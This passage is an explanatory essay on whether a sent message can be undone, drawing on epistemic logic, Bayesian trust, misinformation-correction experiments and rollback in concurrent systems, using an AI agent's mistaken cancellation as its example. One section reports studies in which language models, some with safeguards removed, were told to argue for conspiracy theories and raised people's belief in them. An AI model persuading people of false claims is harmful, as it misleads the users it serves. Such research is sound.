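The corresponding theorem on gaining knowledge limits what the sender can know. If $q$ doesn't know something, and later $p$ knows that $q$ knows it, then a message must have travelled from $q$ to $p$. An agent that sends a retraction therefore can't know that the recipient has learned of the mistake until it hears back, directly or through others. Even a reply doesn't produce common knowledge, in which everybody knows a fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Chandy and Misra proved that processes in their model can neither gain nor lose common knowledge.

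### Limits of the model

The definition of knowledge uses a process's complete history, so the model assumes perfect recall without evidence. Chandy and Misra mention an alternative in which a process can't tell two computations apart if its present internal state is the same in both, and they write that most of their results still apply. But under this alternative, knowledge about messages does not always persist, because a process may return to its initial state after handling each message. Its state is then the same as if the message had never come, so it no longer knows that anyone sent it.

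The model also excludes forgery by assuming that every message received was actually sent. Someone who receives an email that might be forged knows only that an email arrived. Knowledge in the model is also a designer's description of the system, and Fagin and colleagues stress that a process can't necessarily answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. A person could "know" about an old message that never comes to mind.

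Chandy and Misra say that most of their results don't carry over to belief. This matters for retractions because an agent's mistaken message usually produces a false belief, which the retraction is meant to change. Whether beliefs can return to what they were is a separate question.

### Removing possibilities and adding them back

Dynamic epistemic logic represents people's beliefs using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A person believes whatever is true in every world they consider possible. In the standard version, an announcement removes the worlds where it is false.

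Suppose Alice does not know whether her office door is open. She considers two worlds possible, one with the door open and one with it closed. Bob announces that it is open, which removes the closed world. If he then announces that it is closed, he removes the open world too. Alice believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible, and with no worlds left, that includes every statement, even that the door is both open and closed. No announcement can add a world, so Bob cannot restore the closed world and return Alice to not knowing.

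The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* points out that the simplest announcement puzzles assume every announcement is true and everyone accepts it without question. A mistaken message violates the first assumption, so part of the problem comes from the model.

Belardinelli and Zhang explain in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) that the usual remedy is to rank worlds by plausibility. People then believe what is true in the worlds they find most plausible, and a message can change the ranking without deleting any worlds. If Alice at first thinks the door is closed, Bob can reverse her ranking by telling her it is open, then restore the original ranking by taking that back.

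This fails if Alice started with no opinion. She ranked the two worlds equally until Bob's message put the open one ahead. Belardinelli and Zhang proved that no update of this kind can turn a strict ranking of two such worlds back into a tie. An event that favours one world puts it strictly ahead, and an event that favours neither leaves the old ranking in place. Combining events doesn't help, because a tie would require an endless series of ever more plausible ones. A retraction in this framework can therefore give Alice the opposite belief, but it can't return her to having no opinion.

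Belardinelli and Zhang proposed a different operation, contraction, for announcements that something might be false. Let $R(w)$ be the set of worlds that Alice considers possible when the actual world is $w$. Contraction on a statement $\varphi$ changes this set to

$$
R^{\div\varphi}(w)=
\begin{cases}
R(w)\cup\{v : \varphi \text{ is false at } v\} & \text{if Alice believes } \varphi \text{ at } w\\
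R(w) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

If she believes $\varphi$, she starts to consider every world in which it is false. If she already had doubts, nothing changes.

Whether contraction undoes an earlier announcement depends on how the announcement removed the worlds. If it deleted them from the model, contraction has no effect because there is nothing to add back. If the worlds remain in the model and Alice has only stopped considering them, contraction brings them back. This returns her exactly to where she started if the two door worlds are the only ones, but in a larger model contraction can bring back too many worlds.

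A second question is whether there is a department meeting this afternoon. Alice is unsure about the door but believes the meeting is on.

| Stage | Worlds Alice considers possible | Belief about the door | Belief about the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | open and on; closed and on | None | On |
| Bob says the door is open | open and on | Open | On |
| Bob says it might be closed after all | open and on; closed and on; closed and off | None | None |

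Contraction restored her uncertainty about the door but also removed her belief about the meeting, because it added every world with a closed door, including one she had ruled out for other reasons. In a similar example from Belardinelli and Zhang, a second listener called Clark doesn't know what Alice believes, and they proved that no single contraction gives both of them the intuitively right beliefs. They also note that the opposite order, contracting and then announcing the same statement again, doesn't always restore the original model.

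Their solution is a more general update in which the modeller specifies which worlds each listener starts to consider. It can bring back the world with a closed door and a meeting while leaving out the one without a meeting. This logic can therefore restore earlier beliefs exactly, provided the relevant worlds are still in the model. But the modeller has to build Alice's earlier beliefs into the update. Bob may never have known what they were, in which case he can't put them into his retraction.

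Someone retracting a message also has to reach everyone who received it. In another of their examples, Alice has told Clark that she locked her door, and Bob then tells her privately that it might be open. Alice suspends judgement, but Clark didn't notice the conversation and still believes that the door is closed and that Alice thinks so too, so he is now wrong about Alice. Similarly, a retraction that reaches only some recipients can leave the others wrong about what those recipients now believe.

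Even when Alice's earlier beliefs are recovered exactly in these examples, those beliefs are only about the door and the meeting. The models have no proposition for whether Bob has spoken. If a modeller added one, Alice would believe after the first announcement that Bob had spoken, and hearing him say that the door might be closed would give her no reason to doubt that he had spoken.

### Forgetting, and who controls it

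An obvious objection is that people do forget. *Forgetting complex propositions* (Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues, 2018) models forgetting as an increase in the number of possibilities. To make Alice forget whether the door is open, the model adds two altered copies of the worlds she considers possible. The door is closed in every world of one copy and open in every world of the other, with everything else unchanged, so Alice no longer knows which it is.

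Forgetting what she was told doesn't necessarily return someone to what she knew before. Suppose she knows that the door is open exactly when the meeting is on, so she considers two worlds possible, "open and on" and "closed and off". Bob tells her that the door is open, which leaves only "open and on". If she then forgets whether the door is open, she considers "open and on" and "closed and on" possible. She still thinks the meeting is on, although she learned that only from what Bob said about the door. She also no longer knows that the door is open whenever the meeting is on.

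It is also unclear what it would mean to forget a more complicated message. To stop knowing that the door is open and the meeting is on, Alice only needs to think that one of the two might be false, and it could be either. A statement that joins $n$ such parts can be false in up to $2^n - 1$ ways. Fernández–Duque and colleagues reduce the number of cases by making only one part fail at a time, but they still have to allow for every choice of part. So a single act of forgetting can lead to several states, and the state before the message need not be among them.

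In *Epistemic Skills*, Liang and Wáng (2025) offer a model in which an exact return is possible. What people know in this model depends on their skills. A skill can be anything that helps someone know more, including access to records, such as those on the assassination of President Kennedy. Gaining a skill lets a person tell more possible worlds apart, but all the worlds stay in the model. If she gains a new skill and then loses it, she knows exactly what she knew before. If she is given a set of skills and already had some of them, losing the whole set leaves her with fewer skills than she started with.

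A fact is forgettable in this model if some loss of skills would leave the person not knowing it. Somebody without any skills can't tell any two worlds apart, so every simple fact that isn't true in all worlds is forgettable. But the fact that forgetting is possible in principle doesn't mean the sender can make it happen. Revoking somebody's access to an archive removes a skill in the model, but a real person who has already read the file remembers it.

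In both models, forgetting is an operation the modeller performs on the recipient's mind, and the sender cannot perform it by sending a message. A request to forget an email is another message, and it may well remind the recipient of the first. The recipient may forget the email in time anyway, but the sender can neither make this happen nor observe it. In planning terms, the sender can hope for a weak reversal at best. The exceptions are cases like the backup and the ten-message memory, where somebody other than the recipient controls what the recipient remembers.

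### Restoring a belief without restoring trust

So far, we have treated beliefs as all or nothing. Bayesian models give each belief a probability and update it with every message. They multiply the odds of a claim by the message's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Take a recipient who gives some claim a probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. A message supporting the claim arrives with a likelihood ratio of 9:

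$$\frac{1}{9}\times 9 = 1, \quad\text{so the probability rises to } 0.5.$$

The sender then retracts it, and the retraction has a likelihood ratio of 1/9:

$$1\times\frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{9}, \quad\text{so the probability returns to } 0.1.$$

This works only if the retraction is exactly as strong as the original. With a ratio of 1/3, the probability would fall only to 0.25, even if the recipient reasoned correctly.

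The recipient also has an opinion about the sender. Suppose they began with a probability of 0.9 that the sender was reliable, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that a message followed by its own retraction is ten times likelier from an unreliable sender. The odds become

$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{10} = 0.9, \quad\text{so trust falls to } \frac{0.9}{1.9}\approx 0.47.$$

The two calculations fit together in a single model. Let both kinds of sender be equally accurate in their first messages and differ only in how often they take them back:

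| Probability | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind of sender sends the message | 90% | 10% |
| A reliable sender retracts it | 0.56% | 5% |
| An unreliable sender retracts it | 5.6% | 50% |

The recipient's state of mind then changes as follows. The last row assumes that the sender's next message is about a new claim, to which the recipient again gives a probability of 0.1.

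| What the recipient thinks | At the start | After the message | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the sender is reliable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Probability that the sender will retract its next message | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The recipient's belief about the claim is exactly what it was, but they now consider a future retraction three times as likely. They might reasonably wait before acting on the next message, or ask for confirmation. Someone who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that the retraction had undone everything.

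The fall in trust depends on assuming that unreliable senders are more likely to issue retractions. If careful senders are more willing to admit mistakes, a retraction can be evidence of reliability. If a retraction were twice as likely from a reliable sender as from an unreliable one, trust would rise from 0.9 to about 0.95. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compared several Bayesian models of how people should judge a source and found that small differences in assumptions led to different behaviour.

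A retraction can restore all of the recipient's earlier probabilities only if the message and the retraction together are equally likely under every hypothesis the recipient holds, including those about the sender. This condition can't be met, because one of those hypotheses is that the sender would send the first message at all. A Bayesian who is certain of having received that message gives the hypothesis a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower.

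## How far corrections move people's beliefs back

A retraction might return the recipient's belief about the matter to its earlier strength, even though it can't erase their memory of the message. Psychologists have tested this in many experiments, and corrections usually move people much of the way back, and sometimes all the way or further.

How far a correction moves people back depends on whether researchers measure stated belief, inference or trust. After a correction, people may say that a claim is false but still use it when they reason about something else. They may also trust the claim's source less than before.

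### The continued influence experiment

The continued influence effect is the tendency to keep relying on information after learning that it is false. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, tested for it with a story that psychologists have used since the 1980s. Participants read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time, and can't go back. The sixth message suggests that somebody carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. In the thirteenth, a police investigator reports that the closet was empty. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and researchers count how often they blame the paint or gas.

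That count needs something to compare it with. One baseline is a group that reads the false cause and never sees a correction, which shows how much the correction achieved. The other is a group that never reads the false cause at all. For reversibility the second comparison matters more, because this group stands in for the state before the message. (A rating that the same people gave before the message can do the same job.)

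If $M_{\text{false}}$ is the average score without a correction, $M_{\text{corrected}}$ the score with one, and $M_{\text{none}}$ the score of people who never saw the false claim, then

$$\text{share undone}=\frac{M_{\text{false}}-M_{\text{corrected}}}{M_{\text{false}}-M_{\text{none}}}.$$

A correction that has no effect scores 0, and one that brings beliefs all the way back, on average, scores 1. Suppose people who read about the paint blame it four times without a correction and twice with one, while people who never read about it blame it once. The correction has then undone two thirds of the effect.

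### Estimates from many experiments

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, consistently find that corrections work, but their estimates of how much false belief remains differ. They often report Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. In *Debunking* (2017), Chan, Jones and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections had a large effect ($d$ = 1.14 to 1.33), but the misinformation still had an effect after it was corrected ($d$ = 0.75 to 1.06).

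Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a much smaller effect remained after a correction. They estimated a correlation of −0.05, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.1, which was barely statistically significant. The two estimates of the remaining effect therefore differ by a factor of at least seven.

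In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) report that correcting misinformation about science had an effect of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They were answering critics of their earlier meta-analysis, which combined the effect of corrections with the persistence of misinformation, counting persistence as negative. The combined figure was 0.19 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. A combined figure of zero would mean that the correction's effect was as large as the misinformation's remaining effect, but some readers took the result to mean that corrections do nothing.

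Only 28% of the experiments behind those figures measured both the correction's effect and what persisted, so nobody can calculate what share the correction undid in the rest. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that such averages shouldn't be taken at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. I think the disagreement above is reason enough to look at single experiments instead.

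### Remembering a correction and still using the false claim

Forgetting a correction only partly explains why people keep relying on the misinformation it corrected. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, gave 365 people the warehouse story as a series of social media posts. Readers who saw no correction blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as those who saw one. But 27% of the people who read a plain correction remembered it and still blamed the paint or gas at least once.

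Other readers also learned why the first report was wrong. Some read that it was an honest mistake, and others that it was a lie. Neither explanation made the correction noticeably more effective. These results give no reason to expect that an agent would remove more of a message's influence by adding "I sent this in error" to its retraction.

The subject of the story made a much bigger difference. In a second experiment with 158 people, 65% of those who read a plain correction of the warehouse story remembered the correction and still used the false cause. Only 22% did so for a story with the same structure about a van crash falsely blamed on a drunk driver. Each group had only about 20 people, and Connor Desai and Reimers don't know why the results differed between the stories.

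Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read 12 pairs of short news articles. The first article in each pair gave a cause for an event, for example that somebody had lit a fire deliberately. The second left that cause unchanged, gave a new one (lightning), or gave the new one with a reminder of the original. The students then answered questions about what they remembered and rated statements that depended on the cause, such as whether it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score on the rated statements (the inference score) means more reliance on the original cause.

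| Second article | Recalled the original cause | Recalled that the cause had changed | Inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 0.73 | – | 0.70 |
| New cause only | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| New cause and reminder | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The reminder made students more likely to recall the false cause but less likely to rely on it. A correction can therefore reduce people's use of a mistaken message even while making them remember it better.

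The eye movements suggest that corrections take some effort to absorb. Students spent longer on articles that contained a retraction, even allowing for length, and read faster when the retraction came with a reminder. Reading times alone didn't predict how much a student kept relying on the false cause. Every group read the false cause. Students who had read only about the lightning might still have agreed with some of the statements, so the remaining 0.49 can't all count as continued influence.

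In their 2018 experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers included people who read only the correction, which said that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas had in fact been empty. These people blamed paint and gas about as often as people who had also read the original message. This happened both when participants typed their answers (157 participants) and when they divided points among possible causes (166 participants). Some of what looks like a failure to update may therefore come from simply having the idea in mind. A retraction can also introduce a false claim to somebody who never opened the original email.

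### Impressions of a person

Corrections seem to work better when the false claim is about a person's character, though the evidence is mixed. In three experiments, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (*Did he or didn't he?*, 2025) had people read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were neutral, but some readers saw one that accused him of something bad, and some of those readers later saw a retraction. Everyone then rated how likable John was.

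The table compares these ratings with those of a control group that never read the accusation. The differences are regression coefficients, and the last column shows the share undone, calculated with the formula.

| Accusation | Participants | Difference without retraction | Difference after retraction | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 301 | −0.74 | −0.15 | 80% |
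| Kicked his dog in the head | 300 | −1.51 | −0.31 | 79% |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | 301 | −0.69 | +0.08 | 112% |

Mickelberg and colleagues report continued influence in one of three experiments, because only the accusation about the dog left a statistically significant trace after its retraction. But the retraction undid about the same share of the damage from the accusation about the affair. The dog story had done twice as much damage, so the remaining fifth was easier to detect. Further tests couldn't establish that the effects in the other two experiments were negligible, and pooling all three was inconclusive. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the true effect may be very small.

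*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports that corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation equally, but only negative misinformation still influenced attitudes afterward, because its initial effect was larger. If a correction removes a fixed share of a message's effect, more of the effect remains when it was larger to begin with.

### When a correction goes past the starting point

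In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested corrections of claims that a language model had persuaded people to believe. American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. Each then had a text conversation with a model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. In the first study, the typical conversation lasted about five minutes.

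Everyone whose model had argued for the theory then went through a debriefing. They read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a fresh copy of a model, which had the whole earlier conversation and was told to rebut each false claim in it. Finally, they rated the theory a third time.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. About half of the participants in each talked to a model that argued for their theory, with these results:

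| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, both groups | 1,092 | 814 |
| Change after the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change after the debriefing | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.81 | −3.20 |

The debriefing undid about 140% of the model's effect in the first study and about 130% in the second. The columns don't add up exactly because the first row of changes is adjusted for people's starting beliefs.

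In a third study, with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, and it raised belief by just 4.55 points. A fourth study, with 1,272 participants, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, while the other three raised belief substantially. Corrections again reversed the effect.

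In planning theory, reversing an action means returning to the original state, so a belief that ends 5.81 points below its starting level has not been reversed, and neither has one that ends 5.81 points above it. In this experiment the lower belief was probably an improvement, since a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, but it was still not the original belief. Overshooting does harm when the original belief was correct. For example, if an agent insists too forcefully that a cancellation was a mistake, the supplier might ignore a real one later.

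The overshoot probably occurred because the debriefing argued against the theory as well as withdrawing what the first model had said. Argument alone can lower belief. In the first study, people whose model argued against their theory from the start lowered their ratings by 12.1 points. A correction that contains new arguments therefore has its own effect on belief, which may not exactly cancel the effect of the original claims.

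Averages also hide differences between individuals. One participant in the second study rated their belief in a chemtrail theory at 49 before the conversation, 99 after it, and 10 at the end. Even if the average had returned to its starting point, some people could have finished far above their original belief and others far below it.

### Whether the effect of a correction lasts

Costello and colleagues collected all three ratings in one sitting, so their results show that a correction can reverse a fresh belief but not how long the reversal lasts. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, which compared people's reliance on misinformation with and without a delay, suggests the reversal may fade. Without a delay, the correction accounted for 49% of the variation in scores that other factors in the analysis didn't explain. With a delay, it accounted for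 7%. The delay also weakened the misinformation's effect, but by less, from 43% to 15%.

The closest study with a longer follow-up is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). A language model argued against conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Arguing with the model lowered belief by about seven points in both cases, compared with a conversation about something else.

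One to two months later, researchers asked returning participants about a different event. People from the Trump experiment were less inclined to suspect a hidden truth behind a second assassination attempt. People from the Kirk experiment were no less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later church attack, although they scored slightly lower on conspiracy beliefs in general. The participants had formed their original beliefs without the model's help, so the follow-ups don't show whether a retraction keeps working against a claim that the same sender made.

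### Trust, and the false missile alert in Hawaii

There is less evidence about trust in the source. In the first study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after the model argued for a conspiracy theory. But participants gave that rating before they learned in the debriefing that the model had misled them.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) describe an experiment by Green and Donahue in which people who learned that a report was false thought worse of its author if the author had lied than if there had been a mix-up. The report continued to influence their beliefs about the story equally in both cases, so a lower opinion of the author didn't mean less reliance on the report.

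The false missile alert in Hawaii shows why the difference matters outside the laboratory. On January 13, 2018, the state's emergency management agency mistakenly sent a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. The belief that a missile was coming was unusually easy to correct, because no missile came. But a resident who remembers the false alarm could reasonably hesitate at the next alert. The Bayesian account of retraction predicts this hesitation in anyone who takes a false alarm as a sign that the sender is unreliable. Asking residents whether there had been a missile would not measure it. The correction also could not undo the 38 minutes of fear or whatever people did in that time.

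### From laboratory stories to working correspondence

The warehouse fire, the news articles and the statements about John are short texts that researchers wrote for people with no stake in them. The conspiracy experiments used beliefs that people really held but rarely had to act on. None of these experiments tested a supplier who receives a mistaken cancellation from a customer.

Some differences should make a business email easier to correct than the warehouse story. The supplier can reread both messages and ask questions, which readers of the story couldn't do. The correction also comes from the sender of the original, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. Finally, one explanation of continued influence is that people prefer a complete but false account of an event to a true one with a gap in it, and telling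 the supplier that the order stands leaves no such gap.

Other differences suggest that corrections may work less well in an office than in experiments. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections are less effective when the original source was credible or some time has passed, and a regular customer's email is credible by default. Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell* found that real-world misinformation is harder to correct than misinformation constructed for a study. Some experiments use topics closer to office life. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* used trust-based working time, in which employees organise their own hours, because participants were unlikely to know much or feel strongly about it. However, the participants were only reading about a policy and did not have an order to fill.

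The percentages from these experiments therefore don't transfer to the bakery, but the gap between what people say they believe and what they infer plausibly does. If the bakery explains that the cancellation was a mistake, the supplier will probably say, correctly, that the order stands. But it may already have concluded from the first email that the bakery is short of money, and a retraction that mentions only the order gives it no reason to reconsider. The cancellation could still count against the bakery when the supplier later decides how much credit to offer.

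## What undoing requires once others have acted

Even if a supplier fully accepts the bakery's correction, it may have already resold the flour. A retraction can correct people's beliefs, but they may have acted on their earlier beliefs before it arrives. Getting the flour back means undoing the resale, which the bakery's agent can't do because the resale was the supplier's action.

Concurrency theory, the study of programs that run at the same time and affect one another, describes exactly how undoing works when several parties act.

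### Undoing the consequences first

The undo button in a text editor reverses the last action, then the one before it. When several parties act at once, there may be no single last action. *Bridging Causal Reversibility and Time Reversibility* (Bernardo and Mezzina, 2022) notes that timestamps are little help because the clocks of separate machines are hard to synchronize. Theorists therefore use cause instead of time to decide what can be undone. *A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages* (Bernadet and Lanese, 2016) gives the standard rule, called causal-consistent reversibility, under which a system can undo an action once it has undone every action that depends on it.

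They define dependence through its opposite. The modeller decides which pairs of actions count as independent, written $u \perp v$, subject to a condition on order. If $u$ followed by $v$ leads from $M_1$ to $M_3$, then $v$ followed by $u$ must be possible too, and must end in the same place:

$$M_1 \xrightarrow{u} M_2 \xrightarrow{v} M_3 \ \text{ and } \ u \perp v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M_1 \xrightarrow{v} M_2' \xrightarrow{u} M_3 \ \text{ for some } M_2'.$$

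Take a morning with three parties: the bakery's agent, the supplier and a pizzeria.

1. *Cancel*: the agent cancels the bakery's flour order.
2. *Hours*: the agent changes the opening hours on the bakery's website.
3. *Resell*: the supplier sells the flour to the pizzeria.
4. *Menu*: the pizzeria adds a lunch menu that it couldn't offer without the flour.

The resale depends on the cancellation, because the supplier couldn't have sold the flour while holding it for the bakery. The lunch menu depends on the resale, and therefore on the cancellation, although the pizzeria may never have heard of the bakery. The opening hours are independent of everything else.

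Bernadet and Lanese treat two histories as equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. This morning's actions have four equivalent histories, which differ only in where *hours* comes. A party can undo an action if it comes last in one of these histories, which means that every later action that hasn't been undone is independent of it. At first only *menu* and *hours* qualify. *Resell* qualifies once *menu* is undone, and *cancel* qualifies once *resell* is undone.

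| Order of undoing | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| menu, resell, hours, cancel | Yes | It exactly reverses what happened |
| hours, menu, resell, cancel | Yes | Nothing depends on the opening hours |
| menu, resell, cancel, hours | Yes | The opening hours don't depend on the cancellation |
| menu, cancel, resell, hours | No | The resale still stands when the agent tries to undo the cancellation |
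| cancel, menu, resell, hours | No | The resale and the lunch menu both still stand |

The rule allows four of the 24 possible orders. A text editor's undo button would allow only the exact reverse order. Bernadet and Lanese obtain this behavior as the special case in which no two different actions are independent.

Undoing the actions in a forbidden order would create situations that could never have arisen going forward. If the agent undid the cancellation first, the supplier would have sold flour that it was holding for a customer who never cancelled. Bernardo and Mezzina explain that, under the rule, going backward never leads to a state that was previously inaccessible.

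Going backward also requires a record. If a supplier has just changed its price to €20, the new price doesn't show whether the old one was €22 or €25, so the record must contain enough to recover the old price. In one of the two designs that Bernardo and Mezzina describe, each process keeps a stack of its own past actions, and undoing an action removes it from the stack. A program that undoes the receipt of a message therefore keeps no trace of it, but a sender can't make a person forget a message.

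*Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a simplified version of the programming language Go, in which processes put messages into queues and take them out. A process can undo a send only while its message is in the queue. If another process has taken the message out, that process must first put it back. An email that the supplier hasn't read is like a message still in the queue.

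In an example from Oguchi and colleagues, one process keeps sending the number 0, another keeps sending 1, and a third divides 2 by whatever it receives, so it crashes on a 0. A programmer looking for the fault wants to undo only the steps that led to that 0. If the order of the message queue were taken literally, the harmless 1s would count among those steps too. Oguchi and colleagues let the system reorder independent messages and prove that this never produces a process state the program couldn't have reached. By the same reasoning, undoing the cancellation needn't disturb an unrelated email that arrived after it.

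### How rollback spreads from sender to receiver

Crashes also force computer programs to return to an earlier state. A crashed program restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and loses whatever it did after that. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains how this can force other programs to go back too. If the sender of a message returns to a point before it sent the message, the receiver must return to a point before it received it. Otherwise the receiver would have a message that, according to the sender's restored state, was never sent.

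A combination of process states is consistent if, whenever one process's state reflects receiving a message, the sender's state reflects sending it. The combination can still be consistent if a message has been sent but not received, because that message is in transit.

Suppose that the agent sent the cancellation at 9:00 and could somehow return to 8:59.

| Party | Must return to a point before | Otherwise |
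|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 10:00, when it read the email | It has read an email that nobody sent |
| Pizzeria | 11:00, when it bought the flour | It has bought flour that nobody sold |
| A regular guest | 12:00, when she heard about the lunch menu | She knows of a menu that nobody announced |

Elnozahy and colleagues call this rollback propagation. It can spread well beyond the parties in the table, because a process can return only to states it saved. Suppose the supplier's latest checkpoint is from 7:00, and at 8:00 it promised a café some sugar. Returning to 7:00 takes back the promise, so the café has to go back too, although it had nothing to do with the flour. If the café's latest checkpoint is from the evening before, everyone it has dealt with since then must also go back. In the worst case, all the processes return to the start, which is known as the domino effect.

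Designers prevent this by having processes coordinate their checkpoints or log what happens to them. With a log, the supplier can return to 7:00, replay the morning up to 9:59, and keep its promise to the café.

Recovery requires less than reversibility as planning theory defines it. The recovered state only has to be one that could have occurred in a run without failures, even if it never did. For example, an agent's state at 8:59, a supplier's at 9:59 and a pizzeria's at 10:59 form a consistent combination, though the three were never in those states at the same time.

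### What these theories assume about the parties

Two approaches to undoing computation depend on conditions that people meet poorly. Elnozahy and colleagues assume a fixed number of processes that communicate only through messages, each with storage that survives a crash. Causal-consistent reversibility also needs a complete history.

The supplier probably has the email and the invoice, but it may have no record that it sold the flour because of the email. If it would have found flour for the pizzeria anyway, the sale doesn't depend on the cancellation and doesn't need to be undone. Nobody can tell from the documents alone whether it would have, and the supplier may not be sure itself.

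Nor can anyone restore the supplier, which remembers the email, to an earlier state.

Unlike a program that the system rolls back, the pizzeria can refuse. It bought the flour in good faith and has plans for it. The pizzeria also wasn't part of the exchange when the agent sent the email, so a list of affected parties made at 9:00 would have left it out.

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides the actions of a computer system into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, don't need to be undone. The system can undo protected actions, such as changing a database record, and must do so if the task fails. Nobody can undo real actions, such as dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wings, however good the records are. Gray compares the system's log to the string Theseus unrolled on his way into the Labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but could not bring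 back the Minotaur he had killed.

Under the rule about dependence, a real action also prevents the earlier actions it depends on from being fully undone. Suppose the pizzeria has already baked with the flour. It can't undo that, so the supplier can't fully undo the resale, and the agent can't fully undo the cancellation, even if everyone wants to help.

The same problem arises inside databases, even when no cash dispenser is involved. A transaction is a group of changes that must succeed or fail together. When it is complete, the system commits it, and Gray counts commitment itself as a real action. Suppose one transaction reads the results of another that then fails. Undoing the failed transaction means also undoing the one that read its results, but that one may already have committed. Databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's results from other transactions until it commits, which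 is a form of delaying output. The bakery's agent instead sent the supplier an email that nobody had checked.

Keeping track of who depends on whom also requires a lot of record-keeping. Gray describes a system proposed by Davies and Bjork that would have stored the chain of dependencies along with the data, so that anyone who found an error could send the corrected value to every transaction that had used the wrong one. Most people who considered the idea gave up on it because of the bookkeeping, and Wood, at the University of Newcastle, showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. In my own example, if every action leads two other parties to act, then after ten rounds 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 actions depend on the first one.

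### When later actions can stand

Sometimes much of what happens after a mistake doesn't depend on it. For quantities that change only by addition and subtraction, Gray's method is to record the size of each change instead of the old value.

Suppose the supplier has 100 unreserved sacks of flour and 20 more set aside for the bakery. The cancellation releases the 20, which makes 120. The pizzeria buys 30, which leaves 90. If the supplier undid the cancellation by restoring the old value, it would write 100 in its books and lose track of the pizzeria's purchase. If it subtracted 20 instead, it would get the correct number, 70, and wouldn't need to tell the pizzeria.

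Now suppose the supplier had no unreserved flour. The cancellation releases 20 sacks, the pizzeria buys all of them, and subtracting 20 to restore the bakery's order would leave −20. This time the supplier can't fill the order without getting more flour.

The condition on independent actions leads to the same conclusions. If the supplier had 100 sacks to spare, the pizzeria could have bought its 30 before or after the cancellation, so the two actions are independent. If the supplier had none to spare, the pizzeria could have bought flour only after the cancellation, so they aren't. Whether the agent's mistake involves the pizzeria depends on the supplier's stock, which the agent probably can't see. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method could be extended beyond additions and subtractions, and many things people do in response to a message, such as hiring somebody or publishing an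 article, aren't quantities.

### Undoing as a joint ability

In planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of *the agent's* actions leads back to the earlier state. Let $D(a)$ be the set of actions not yet undone that depend on the agent's action $a$, directly or through other actions. Under the causal rule, everything in $D(a)$ must be undone before $a$, and each action must be undone by whoever took it. The agent can therefore undo $a$ alone only if $D(a)$ contains nobody else's actions. Otherwise, everyone with actions in $D(a)$ must be both able and willing to undo them.

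Reversibility then becomes an ability that a group of people may or may not have, rather than a property of the agent's action, and it changes while the agent does nothing. In the example with no spare flour, the agent could have withdrawn its email alone at 9:30. At 11:30 it would have needed the supplier and the pizzeria, and once the pizzeria had started baking, no group could have reversed it. The email and the state in which the agent sent it are the same in all three cases, so a designer who inspects only those can't distinguish the cases. Waghmare and Sufi's rule avoids this problem by classifying anything deliberately delivered to outsiders as irreversible from the start.

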